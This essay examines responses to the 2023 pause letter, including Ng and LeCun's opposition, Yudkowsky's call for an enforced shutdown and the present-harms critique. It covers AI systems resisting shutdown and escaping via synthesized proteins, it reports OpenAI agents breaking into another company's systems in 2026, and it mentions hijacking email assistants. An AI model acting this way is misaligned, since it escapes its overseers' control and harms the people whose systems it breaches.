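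LeCun objected on principle. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* he called the request "a new wave of obscurantism" because it would slow the growth of knowledge. He favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but saw no point in regulating research and development, which might itself make the technology safer. He cited the example of the printing press, which the Catholic Church resisted and which brought religious wars but also the Enlightenment. The Ottoman Empire stopped the press and, as LeCun tells it, became an intellectual backwater.

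LeCun weakened this argument a few minutes later when he complained that OpenAI had turned from an open research laboratory into a maker of products that reveals nothing about how they work. "This is product development," he said. "It's not AI R&D." OpenAI was the company that FLI most wanted to stop. If its training runs are product development, a pause would do little harm to public knowledge, and under LeCun's own rule governments may regulate the result. He could still argue that they should wait until the product is ready for release. The Ottoman ban is also a poor match for FLI's request, since it lasted far longer than six months and was not limited to a few of the largest presses.

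Neither man thought human-level AI was near. LeCun was sure machines would match people in every domain within decades, but not through scaling up language models alone. He asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that does not exist. He also denied that such machines would want to dominate us. Humans have that drive because they are a social species, he argued, and engineers need not build it into machines. Ng imagined that reaching human-level AI would take fifty years, and he could not see how a six-month pause near the start would help.

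Ng also thought the pause would do real damage, because a better model than GPT-4 would help people in education, health care and much else. But if half a year hardly matters over fifty, it's hard to see why losing it should be so harmful. Ng could reply that the benefits are close and the dangers far away, so a pause would delay the benefits and do nothing about the dangers. That is consistent, but it depends entirely on his forecast that the dangers are decades off.

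He rejected the comparison with Asilomar for a similar reason. The biologists of the 1970s were working with viruses that could have escaped and that no government could have switched off, whereas governments can make companies shut down their servers. This is probably his best point, but it holds only for models that outsiders have not copied and that run solely on their developer's machines. Mowshowitz gave the example of LLaMA, a language model from LeCun's employer that was already "in the wild", and saw almost no hope of controlling what people did with it.

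When an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea, LeCun said that if a small trial revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product, but nobody should ban all AI research. FLI had not asked for a ban on research. Instead of a pause, Ng suggested more work on safety, transparency and auditing, along with public money for basic research. The letter's list of seven measures includes auditing and public funding for safety research, so he and FLI disagreed much less about policy than about the pause.

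Bill Gates, whose name pranksters had put on the signature list, told Reuters in *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023) that he could not see how a pause would work globally and that people should focus on how best to use AI. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) also counted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the opponents. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling and said it had no effect. He was right that it did not bring about a pause. The signatories who wanted attention and never expected a pause would not have counted that as a failure, though a critic could say that seeking attention is close to what Hoffman meant by virtue signalling.

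Tyler Cowen objected to government involvement. According to Mowshowitz, who was arguing against him, Cowen's reasons were that regulation does not work as intended, that the United States could lose to China, and that temporary government programmes tend to become permanent. Cowen also thought that signing the letter showed the signatories to be poor forecasters. Mowshowitz replied that the pause was not a government programme. That is true of FLI's first request, but its second was for a government moratorium if companies did not pause, and they did not.

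Rossi, Smith and colleagues, who were current, future and former presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published their own letter, which AAAI printed as "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They wanted to bring researchers, governments, companies and the public together, whereas the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted a halt. Bart Selman signed both letters, though they are often treated as rivals, and his name is third on FLI's list of prominent signatories. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed only the AAAI letter, although he had co-written the report on GPT-4 that FLI cited as evidence that AI now competes with people.

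Henry Kautz, another former president who signed the AAAI letter, wrote more bluntly in a comment under Aaronson's post that the pause letter's signatories were "playing with fire". He predicted that a government moratorium would not stay limited to six months or to language models, and that AI research in the United States and Europe would lose its funding for years while China carried on.

### Which objections count against six months

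Most of these people argued against a six-month pause and a long, enforced halt together, but many of their objections are convincing only against the long halt.

The letter did not define the threshold for the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggests compute as a measure but gives no figure. This would have been a small problem for a six-month pause, because OpenAI knew how much compute it had used for GPT-4 and could have told the few companies that needed to know. The problem would grow over several years as training methods improved, and Altman was already talking about improving models in other ways.

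The difficulty of verifying compliance is a more serious objection, even to a short pause, as the confusion over GPT-5 illustrates. The FAQ does not answer it, and Tegmark's later idea of tracking chips is only a partial answer. But a company that cheated for six months would have gained little, if Mowshowitz is right that pausing would have meant giving up little. A longer pause would increase both the temptation to cheat and the need for inspectors.

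The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied to the objection about China that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The first reply is reasonable if the leading laboratories were well over six months ahead, though FLI gave no evidence that they were. The second will persuade only people who already share FLI's view of the danger. Neither does much to answer Hinton's worry, which was less about who would be ahead than about the danger continuing to grow in China while America paused. That may not matter for six months, with at most four organisations able to go beyond GPT-4. But Hinton and Hassabis are right that China has to be part of any halt meant to last until someone has proved the technology safe.

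A voluntary pause would avoid the problems of enforcement. Mowshowitz conceded that a law strong enough to hold for years would need "extreme dystopian nightmares" and would lock in the current winners, and he had no solution. But he did not consider this an argument against the first six months. Pichai thought a pause could not be effective without governments, while Ng thought government enforcement would be even worse than asking the laboratories to slow down. Anyone who accepts both views has ruled out a pause, however dangerous AI becomes. Mowshowitz found it odd to reject a call for coordination because nobody would coordinate, particularly as OpenAI itself had written that laboratories might one day need to.

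FLI replied to the concern about lost research that the pause would affect very few developers and that work on existing models could go on. A six-month pause would have done little harm to science, and it might even have helped academics who could not keep up with new releases. LeCun's warning applies more strongly to a halt of many years.

Kautz and Cowen claimed that a six-month pause would not end after six months. If they are right, every objection to a long halt is also an objection to the letter. FLI had made their claim easy to believe by asking for "at least" six months without saying what would happen if the safety protocols were not ready by then. Aaronson asked when training could resume, which was the question that most needed an answer, but FLI's FAQ does not answer it. Mowshowitz said he would restart once the existential risk was acceptably small, but he gave no date either.

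### What the companies did

No company paused. On the day of Pichai's interview, Mollman wrote that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing ahead, and by May Google was preparing Gemini, which The Decoder expected to be its most powerful system yet. A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote for FLI that the companies had made "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems". The industry kept pursuing giant models despite Altman's remark about the end of such models.

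OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. The gap was not a pause, because the company released other models in the meantime and Altman had explained the wait by saying that GPT-5 was not ready to train. OpenAI did halt some training in the summer of 2026, after its own agents had broken into another company's systems, but it did so without any agreement with its rivals.

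## Eliezer Yudkowsky: the refusal to sign because six months was too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign, but his reason was nearly the opposite of LeCun's or Ng's: he thought six months was too little. On the evening of 29 March 2023, hours after the letter made the news, TIME published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by governments with airstrikes if necessary.

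Yudkowsky had worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI, his nonprofit research institute, had long preferred technical research to politics, so publicly making demands of governments was a change for him.

### The argument

FLI had warned about AI that can compete with humans. Yudkowsky thought the important line came later, when AI becomes smarter than humans, and that a laboratory could cross it without noticing. He wrote that if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die", which he called "the obvious thing that would happen".

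Yudkowsky argues that someone could in principle make a machine that cares about people, but nobody knows how, and a machine that doesn't care will use the matter we are made of for something else. He thinks keeping it inside a computer wouldn't help for long, because you can already email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and get proteins back, and a clever enough system could use those proteins to build organisms of its own.

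Yudkowsky's essay left out two steps of his argument that he had defended for years elsewhere, and some sympathetic readers complained about this. He believes that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a system doesn't become kind by becoming clever. He also believes that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. The second belief is his answer to LeCun, who said that engineers need not build in a drive to dominate. Yudkowsky thinks the drive would arise without anyone building it in. The essay offered little to persuade readers who doubted either step.

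More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and GPT-4, and Yudkowsky thought that making superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. That is thirty years, or sixty times the length of FLI's pause. The estimate is a loose analogy, since the history of one research problem is a poor guide to how long another will take, but six months would be far too short even if the work took only five years.

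He also did not expect researchers to solve alignment by trial and error, as engineers usually solve problems, because he thought the first serious failure would kill everyone. He wrote that OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment work and that DeepMind had no plan. He said many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because others would continue if they quit. FLI had described the companies in much the same way, but it asked them to stop together, while Yudkowsky wanted everyone else to stop them.

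### What he asked governments to do

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train their models, and to track every GPU sold. Governments and militaries would get no exemptions. He also wanted a ceiling on the compute allowed in any training run, which governments would lower over the years as training methods improved. Lowering the ceiling fixes a weakness in FLI's request, because a fixed threshold becomes less effective each year. Like FLI, he gave no figure.

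Yudkowsky wrote that if he could write the laws himself, he might allow one exception, for AI that solves problems in biology and is not trained on text from the internet. He didn't explain why in the essay. In an interview the next day, he said he hoped for ways to make people more intelligent, because he thought smarter humans had a chance of turning out well and a very smart AI did not.

The essay became notorious for its passage on countries outside the agreement. If one of them was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, others should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

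This ranking makes sense if his premise is right, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and, in his view, a superintelligence would not. It is much harder to defend at lower probabilities. Someone who thinks a training run has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone could easily judge an airstrike on a nuclear power to be more dangerous. In the same interview, Yudkowsky himself gave GPT-5 a better than even chance of not ending the world. He wanted governments to stop it anyway, because nobody could say in advance which run would be fatal.

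People who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger could still share his objection to the letter. Mowshowitz reported that the economist Robin Hanson, who saw little risk from AI of this kind, opposed the letter and noted that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety. FLI had asked for systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and neither man thought six months would be enough to meet that standard.

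MIRI has kept to Yudkowsky's demand for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a proposal from its technical governance team, would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. It would preserve access to current, safe applications of AI, which Yudkowsky's call to shut down every large cluster had left in doubt. It also gives more reasons for a halt than he did, including geopolitical instability and misuse, so a government could support it without sharing his certainty about extinction.

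### Why he withheld his name and Soares did not

In TIME, Yudkowsky called the six-month pause "an improvement on the margin" and said he respected everyone who had signed. He did not sign because he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it".

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director and later its president, preferred Yudkowsky's essay but signed the letter as a first step. He and Yudkowsky wrote a book together in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they hardly disagreed about the danger, but they disagreed about whether to sign a request that both considered inadequate.

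One LessWrong reader of the TIME essay argued for signing, suggesting that a modest measure governments will accept may be worth more than an ambitious one they refuse, and that people who have lived through the first and found it bearable may be readier for the next. Yudkowsky had said something similar about a year before the essay, when he told people who hoped to solve the problem through policy that they should first get a ban on gain-of-function research, because winning an easier case would give them valuable experience. He meant this largely as a challenge to people he considered foolish optimists, but Mowshowitz made the same argument for the pause, as a rehearsal.

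Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard about extinction risk, they tended to say that maybe we should not build such a thing. By 2023 he had come to think that these people deserved to hear how bad the situation was, and not that a six-month halt would fix it. He also thought governments would accept a demand as large as his only if policymakers believed that their own children would otherwise die. A modest request gives them no reason to believe this. Someone who reads that leading experts want half a year to write safety protocols may reasonably conclude that the problem would take about half a year to solve.

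This is a good argument against stopping at the weak request but a less convincing one against making it at all, and Yudkowsky never claimed that the letter did harm. It was Aschenbrenner who feared that a premature alarm would use up the public's willingness to listen. When the interviewer raised a version of this worry and asked Yudkowsky why he didn't wait for GPT-6, he replied that nobody was calling the current systems dangerous, and that he distrusted clever plans to time public support. He also thought that by then companies would have built their newest models into everything, making a halt harder to call, and that a ceiling set at a higher level of capability would leave less time before better training methods made models dangerous.

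Governments and companies refused both requests, so nobody found out whether a short pause would have led to a longer one. Soares, at least, did not weaken his own demands by signing. He still signed texts he would have written differently, including FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being.

When a LessWrong reader later cited the essay as a milestone in MIRI's turn from technical research to policy, Yudkowsky replied that he was no great optimist about policy, but "there is just nothing else left."

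### The briefing room and the airstrikes

The essay reached the White House within two days, though its argument had spent two decades mostly on specialist forums. The Independent reported that Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an expert who said everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause, and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" She and several others in the room chuckled, and she began her answer by remarking on his delivery. In the transcript in Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter*, the laughter comes straight after the words about everyone dying.

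Much of the press focused more on the bombs. Futurism summed up Yudkowsky's solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research.

He replied on 31 March that he had not suggested this. He meant that allies should be willing to destroy a dangerous datacentre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted allies to announce this in advance because a country that expected them to back down might build one anyway and end up in a war neither side intended.

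He was right about what he had written, and the claim in Vice's article was wrong. Vice's headline is closer to the essay, since he did put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The correction did not answer the main objection, because bombing a datacentre in Russia or China would be an act of war whichever bombs the attackers used. Yudkowsky conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so Osirak is weak evidence about striking a nuclear power, which was the case that worried his critics.

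Others accused him of calling for violence. He answered that every law ultimately rests on force, that he had been frank about the downside so that honest opponents could argue against accepting it, and that lawful force is different from private violence. The LessWrong reader who had defended modest first steps admired the frankness but rejected the distinction, since a person whom the police shoot legally is still dead. The reader had signed none of the letters, expecting that without enforcement only the most ethical developers would comply.

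Some of his allies were alarmed too. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it takes AI risk seriously. On its forum, one commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was disturbed that such a prominent member of the movement wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter saw this as a reason to heed warnings about naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing extreme things because a calculation seems to favour them.

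Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt his proposal. He wrote that he expected everyone to die and had spent twenty years trying to have better options than the proposal.

### Whether the essay helped the letter or hurt it

There are signs that Yudkowsky's more extreme demand made the letter look reasonable. Business Insider covered the two together, presenting Yudkowsky as someone who thought the letter didn't go far enough. One LessWrong commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had noticed that many people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, suspected the letter's signatories of losing the AI race and wanting to hold back the winners. The commenter thought the essay made it clearer that the motive was different. Musk's new company had given people some reason for that suspicion, but it would be hard to suspect Yudkowsky of wanting time to train a rival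 to GPT-4.

The signs of damage are about as strong. Doocy brought up the essay, not the letter, so the White House press corps heard the case for a pause in its most extreme form. Mowshowitz, who shared much of Yudkowsky's view of the risk, wrote that the loudest replies used the airstrikes as an excuse to ignore every argument about extinction, and that he would have left out the two most quoted sentences. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and the effects of the essay and the letter are very hard to separate because TIME published the essay on the day the letter became news, which left the public little time to see one without the other.

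Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed. By October 2025, when he wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he considered this a mistake. He wrote that opponents had for years used the letter as a "club" against anyone who suggested that future AI might be dangerous, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023.

Mowshowitz is only one commentator, but if his impression is right, opponents were still using the six-month request as their example of an extreme position two and a half years later. That would count against the idea that Yudkowsky made FLI look moderate, at least for long. It would also support Yudkowsky's side of the argument with Soares. FLI asked for little and still got a reputation for asking for far too much, so it may have gained less from its modesty than Soares had hoped.

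## The authors of "Stochastic Parrots" and other critics: the objection that it feared the wrong dangers

While Yudkowsky complained that FLI had understated the danger of superintelligence, other critics objected to FLI raising the subject at all. They were worried about what AI companies were already doing to workers, artists and the public, and they thought the letter would draw attention away from it. Four of them had a particular grievance because FLI had cited their paper to support the letter's opening sentence.

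### The paper that FLI cited

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether a language model can be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major was also based. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, were known for their work in AI ethics. Models were growing very fast at the time. The largest in their table had about 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, compared with 340 million for BERT two years earlier.

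"Stochastic Parrots" began with environmental harm. By one estimate, training a large model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. That figure included an automated search for the best design, and a single training run of BERT took only about as much energy as a flight across America, so it is a poor guide to a typical training run. The paper's main point was that climate change was harming people in places like the Maldives and flooded parts of Sudan, while nobody was building comparable models in their languages.

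They also argued that web text, even in huge amounts, is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men. The makers of another collection threw out every page containing a word from a list of about 400, mostly about sex, which would have removed a lot of innocent writing by gay and transgender people along with the pornography. Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

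They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their account, it stitches pieces of language together according to probability, without reference to what the pieces mean. Developers train it to predict strings of text from the surrounding text, so on this view it has access to the form of language but not to its meaning. It can still do well on tests of understanding, but they cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the tests and found no understanding behind the scores. They argued that readers supply the meaning themselves, because people can't help looking for a speaker behind fluent sentences.

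Software that generates text can hurt people without being intelligent. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Researchers had also got GPT-3 to write like a conspiracy theorist, and extremists could use such text to fill their recruitment forums with posts from fake supporters.

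FLI cited "Stochastic Parrots" for the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Tegmark later defended the citations by saying FLI claimed only that the people it cited endorsed that one sentence. But Bender and her co-authors do not endorse it, since they had argued that language models understand nothing. FLI could have cited them accurately for the claim that large language models harm people.

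The two texts recommended similar things. "Stochastic Parrots" advocated backing off "from the path of ever larger" language models in 2021, and the FLI letter wanted laboratories to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". Bender noticed the overlap, and VentureBeat quoted her saying that the paper had warned of a "headlong" rush to bigger models. She objected to the letter's reasoning, since in her view the risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'".

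### The reply of 31 March

The four published their reply through DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. They supported FLI's request for watermarks and provenance systems and said they had proposed the same in 2021, though their paper had only asked whether developers could watermark synthetic text. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide the future of AI, but they didn't want academics to decide it either, because many academics enjoying the AI boom depend on Silicon Valley for money.

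They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" outweighed all this. By hype they meant phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which exaggerate what the systems can do. They argued that such language encourages people to trust a chatbot's output and shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. When a chatbot spreads falsehoods, calling it a "digital mind" makes it seem to be at fault, rather than the company that released a text generator it knew to be unreliable. The point about responsibility would hold even if the systems were as capable as FLI believed, because a company would still have chosen to build and release them.

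The reply lists three current harms and claims that FLI addressed none of them. That is true of the first, the exploitation of workers and theft of data, but too strong for the other two, the explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. FLI asked whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda, and it called for the watermarks that the reply had just praised. Its line about unelected leaders concerns concentrated power, though FLI offered no remedy beyond regulation in general.

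In their reply, Bender and her co-authors blamed FLI's priorities on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, usually because the people yet to be born may vastly outnumber everyone alive today if humanity survives. If each of them counts as much as we do, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can be worth more than a large benefit to the living. Bender and her co-authors also associated FLI with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonize space and create trillions of digital people.

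The letter doesn't depend on that arithmetic. If Yudkowsky is right, the victims will be people who are alive now, and Bengio signed while rejecting longtermism. The charge of longtermism matters more for someone who thinks extinction by AI is extremely unlikely, because that person would have to give future people enormous weight to put extinction ahead of wrongful arrests. So the dispute about longtermism is partly about probability. The reply treats the probability as negligible, using words like "hypothetical" and "imaginary", but gives no argument for this. The 2021 paper comes closest to an argument, but it is about what language models understand, not what they might be able to do.

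The four wanted rules requiring companies to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products put out. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants at automated borders, gig workers, artists, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output. These rules would have covered GPT-4, which FLI had exempted from its pause, and disclosure would have given FLI the threshold that its letter lacked. The rules would do much less about a model whose capabilities made it dangerous, but the four did not expect such a model.

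They also disliked the letter's fatalism. FLI hoped that a long "AI summer" would give society a chance to adapt, and they answered that nobody is obliged to adapt to what a few privileged people decide to build. They saw the race as a series of decisions made for profit, and argued that its speed was not the only thing people could choose. In a footnote, they objected that FLI had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects when it had already caused catastrophes.

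### Musk's money

Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google and now worked at the AI company Hugging Face, went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying FLI was treating questionable ideas as given and asserting "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

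Musk was the obvious supporter to suspect of self-interest. Reuters first called his foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation gave FLI €3,531,696 in 2021, about $4.2 million, and was its largest listed donor. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and that he found it "hilarious" when people said Musk was trying to slow down the competition.

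The money is a good reason to check FLI's claims, but it is weak evidence that Musk shaped them. FLI started work on extreme technological risks in 2014, the year before he gave it $10 million, so he was probably supporting views it already held. The funding matters more because it helps explain who gets heard. An institute with millions to spend can take its priorities to every newspaper, and the people who filter ChatGPT's output cannot. Mitchell's remark about priorities fits this explanation, and she did not claim that Musk had ordered anything.

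Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom FLI had also cited, thought it "pretty rich" of Musk to sign a warning about untruth, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had risen since he bought it. She said Twitter's plan to start charging for research data had already hampered her laboratory's work on misinformation.

Her cited paper doesn't fit the quarrel between the two camps very well. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that people who study existential risk rarely discuss existing AI, although it could affect the chance of other catastrophes. She told Reuters that AI might influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make such risks worse. FLI was right that she connected AI with existential risk, but it cited her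 to support a sentence about human-competitive systems, and she had argued that the risk doesn't depend on them. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whom FLI had also cited, stood by the letter.

### Narayanan and Kapoor, harm by harm

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor had responded to FLI on 29 March in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case FLI had chosen a speculative version of the problem and ignored the one already hurting people.

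On misinformation, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the speculative danger was malicious people using language models to spread a flood of propaganda. They argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign had always been getting people to see the material, not producing it. Open models capable of writing it had been available for a while, and the two had seen no prominent case of anyone using them that way. They thought the real danger was that ordinary users would believe a machine that produces plausible sentences whether or not they are true. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. A story about ChatGPT saving a dog's life with a correct diagnosis went viral, but wrong diagnoses don't get that kind of attention.

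The letter's critics disagreed about its warning that AI could flood information channels with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor called this danger speculative. The Stochastic Parrots group, whose view was closer to the letter's on this point, listed the explosion of synthetic media among harms already happening and had also described how extremists might use GPT-3.

The letter asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs". Narayanan and Kapoor replied that FLI had taken OpenAI's advertising at face value. GPT-4 had done very well on exams for lawyers and doctors, but they argued that tests designed for humans are a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. They called the letter's warning "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so flatters the company selling it. They saw the real harm as a shift of power from workers to companies. Firms had trained image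 generators on artists' work without credit or payment, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. They argued that a pause on new models would not help either group. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, but admitted that the political will was lacking.

The third pair was about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that somebody should think about the long term, but they thought "sci-fi worries" had taken attention and resources from ordinary security. Users had already coaxed confidential details out of nearly every chatbot. An attacker might hijack an AI assistant with access to someone's email, steal personal data, or start a worm that spreads from one assistant to the next. None of this required a better model than those already on sale. According to Techdirt, Narayanan called the letter's questions about nonhuman minds "ridiculous",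 but he also tweeted that these were "valid long-term concerns" which people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. The second remark is more careful, but its criticism of how people use the concerns doesn't establish whether they are true.

The critics' division between real security problems and speculative loss of control has become harder to maintain. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, the incident was both the kind of security breach the critics wanted people to take seriously and a case of a developer failing to control what it had built.

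They also objected to the remedy. FLI compared AI with human cloning, and a pause treats it as something governments can contain. But language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and the knowledge is widespread. A 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA, in roughly the same class as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. This argument is convincing for models a few years behind the frontier but less so for the next frontier model, which by Mowshowitz's count at most four organisations could have trained. Still, if models in GPT-3's class could run on a laptop after about three years, a short pause at the frontier would only postpone the same problem.

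Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that size was no longer the main source of progress and that the new risks would come from the thousands of applications being built around the models. Altman said much the same two weeks later. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to treat AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant. This approach makes sense for the harms they listed, but it helps less with a model that is dangerous before anyone makes a product of it. They did not think FLI had shown that such a model was likely.

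VentureBeat reported that other critics wanted something similar. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution strongly supported independent audits, which were also on FLI's list. Joanna Bryson, a professor in Berlin, wrote that AI products should be made safe through regulation and audits, and complained that FLI had not acknowledged how far the European Union had got with its AI Act. Marcus, who had signed the letter, told its critics that he still thought language models were shallow and nowhere near general intelligence, "but they can still do real damage". Someone could therefore sign without believing the hype, though the letter's text did not make this easy to see.

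### FLI's answer, and the complaint from the other side

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, damage to labour, weapons and environmental degradation. It wrote that present and future problems "are not mutually exclusive", and noted that it had supported the EU's AI Act and the US Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI. In response to the charge of hype, FLI said that no natural law prevents machines from matching people at almost any task. It acknowledged that it might be wrong about this, but said the implications would be profound if it was right.

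The list in the FAQ is close to what Bender and her co-authors cared about, but much of it is missing from the letter, which doesn't mention discrimination or the environment. FLI described its own opinions accurately, but the critics were responding to the letter's text. Saying that the two sets of concerns are compatible doesn't settle much either, since Narayanan called both valid. He and the others claimed that in practice long-term risks were getting the attention that present harms needed.

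FLI did some later work on present harms. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in an open letter on "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats", and in March 2026 it announced a partnership with the state of Florida to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps. In *Our position on AI*, FLI now supports a pause and opposes "giant AI corporations" with near-monopolies. This is evidence that an organisation worried about extinction can also work on present harms, although it doesn't show how FLI divides its money between the two.

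Mowshowitz, who was mainly worried about extinction, had also disliked the letter's mixture of near-term harms and existential questions. Aaronson reasoned that the near-term harms weakened the case for a halt, because people could reply that every new technology has brought such harms. Narayanan and Kapoor instead thought the existential questions spoiled an otherwise reasonable list.

FLI probably gained signatures by mixing present dangers with speculative ones, since the MIT respondents mostly talked about dangers they could already see. Later research on public opinion suggests that this was sensible campaigning. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of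 them work for the Seismic Foundation, which has an interest in which messages work, but the finding is unsurprising.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

After the debate over the letter had ended, critics continued to argue that talk of future AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. In June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that it lets company executives and technologists dominate the conversation. That August, Alex Hanna and Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Bender was still making this argument in May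 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), though by then she was criticizing the companies, which she accused of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines and opening passages, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the stories would differ only in subject.

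Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. As one would expect, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Its perceived capability of causing immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, whereas it should have fallen if such stories crowd out other worries. The increase in the third study was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many tests a few are likely to look significant by chance.

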